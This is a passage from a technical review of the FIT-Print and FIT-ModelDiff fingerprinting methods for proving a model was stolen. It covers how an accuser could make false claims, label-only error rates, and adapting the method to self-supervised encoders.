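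They acknowledge that they have no formal proof against false claims. The coin-toss calculation covers random test images, not ones an accuser has chosen. If the accuser could register a target of only +1s and leave every image unaltered, all models would match it perfectly. The registry would have to choose the target, or at least require a balanced one.

A balanced target might not be enough. An innocent model that ignored the alterations would get 128 bits wrong, so the accuser would need to change its output on only 48 of those 128 images. In a CIFAR-10 experiment by Liu and colleagues, 94.3% of adversarial images fooled an independent classifier. The FIT-Print test penalised large alterations and may not have tried images that strong. A judge should therefore also limit how much the accuser can alter each image.

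The safety margin shrinks if the judge sees only labels. In that setting, innocent models got an average of 36.9% of the bits wrong with FIT-ModelDiff, rather than the 50% expected from coin tosses. If each bit were independently wrong at that rate, an innocent model would be wrongly flagged as stolen about 3.5% of the time. Shao and colleagues observed no false positives in this setting, but the one-in-a-billion figure doesn't apply here.

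FIT-ModelDiff could be adapted to encoders by comparing embeddings instead of class probabilities. As with ArmSSL, shuffling the embedding coordinates wouldn't affect the result. The cut-off would need adjusting and the error rates would need measuring again, because Shao and colleagues tested image classifiers and two text models but no self-supervised image encoders. The method also needs a trusted registry, which doesn't exist yet. Shao and colleagues suggest that intellectual property offices or AI regulators could run one.
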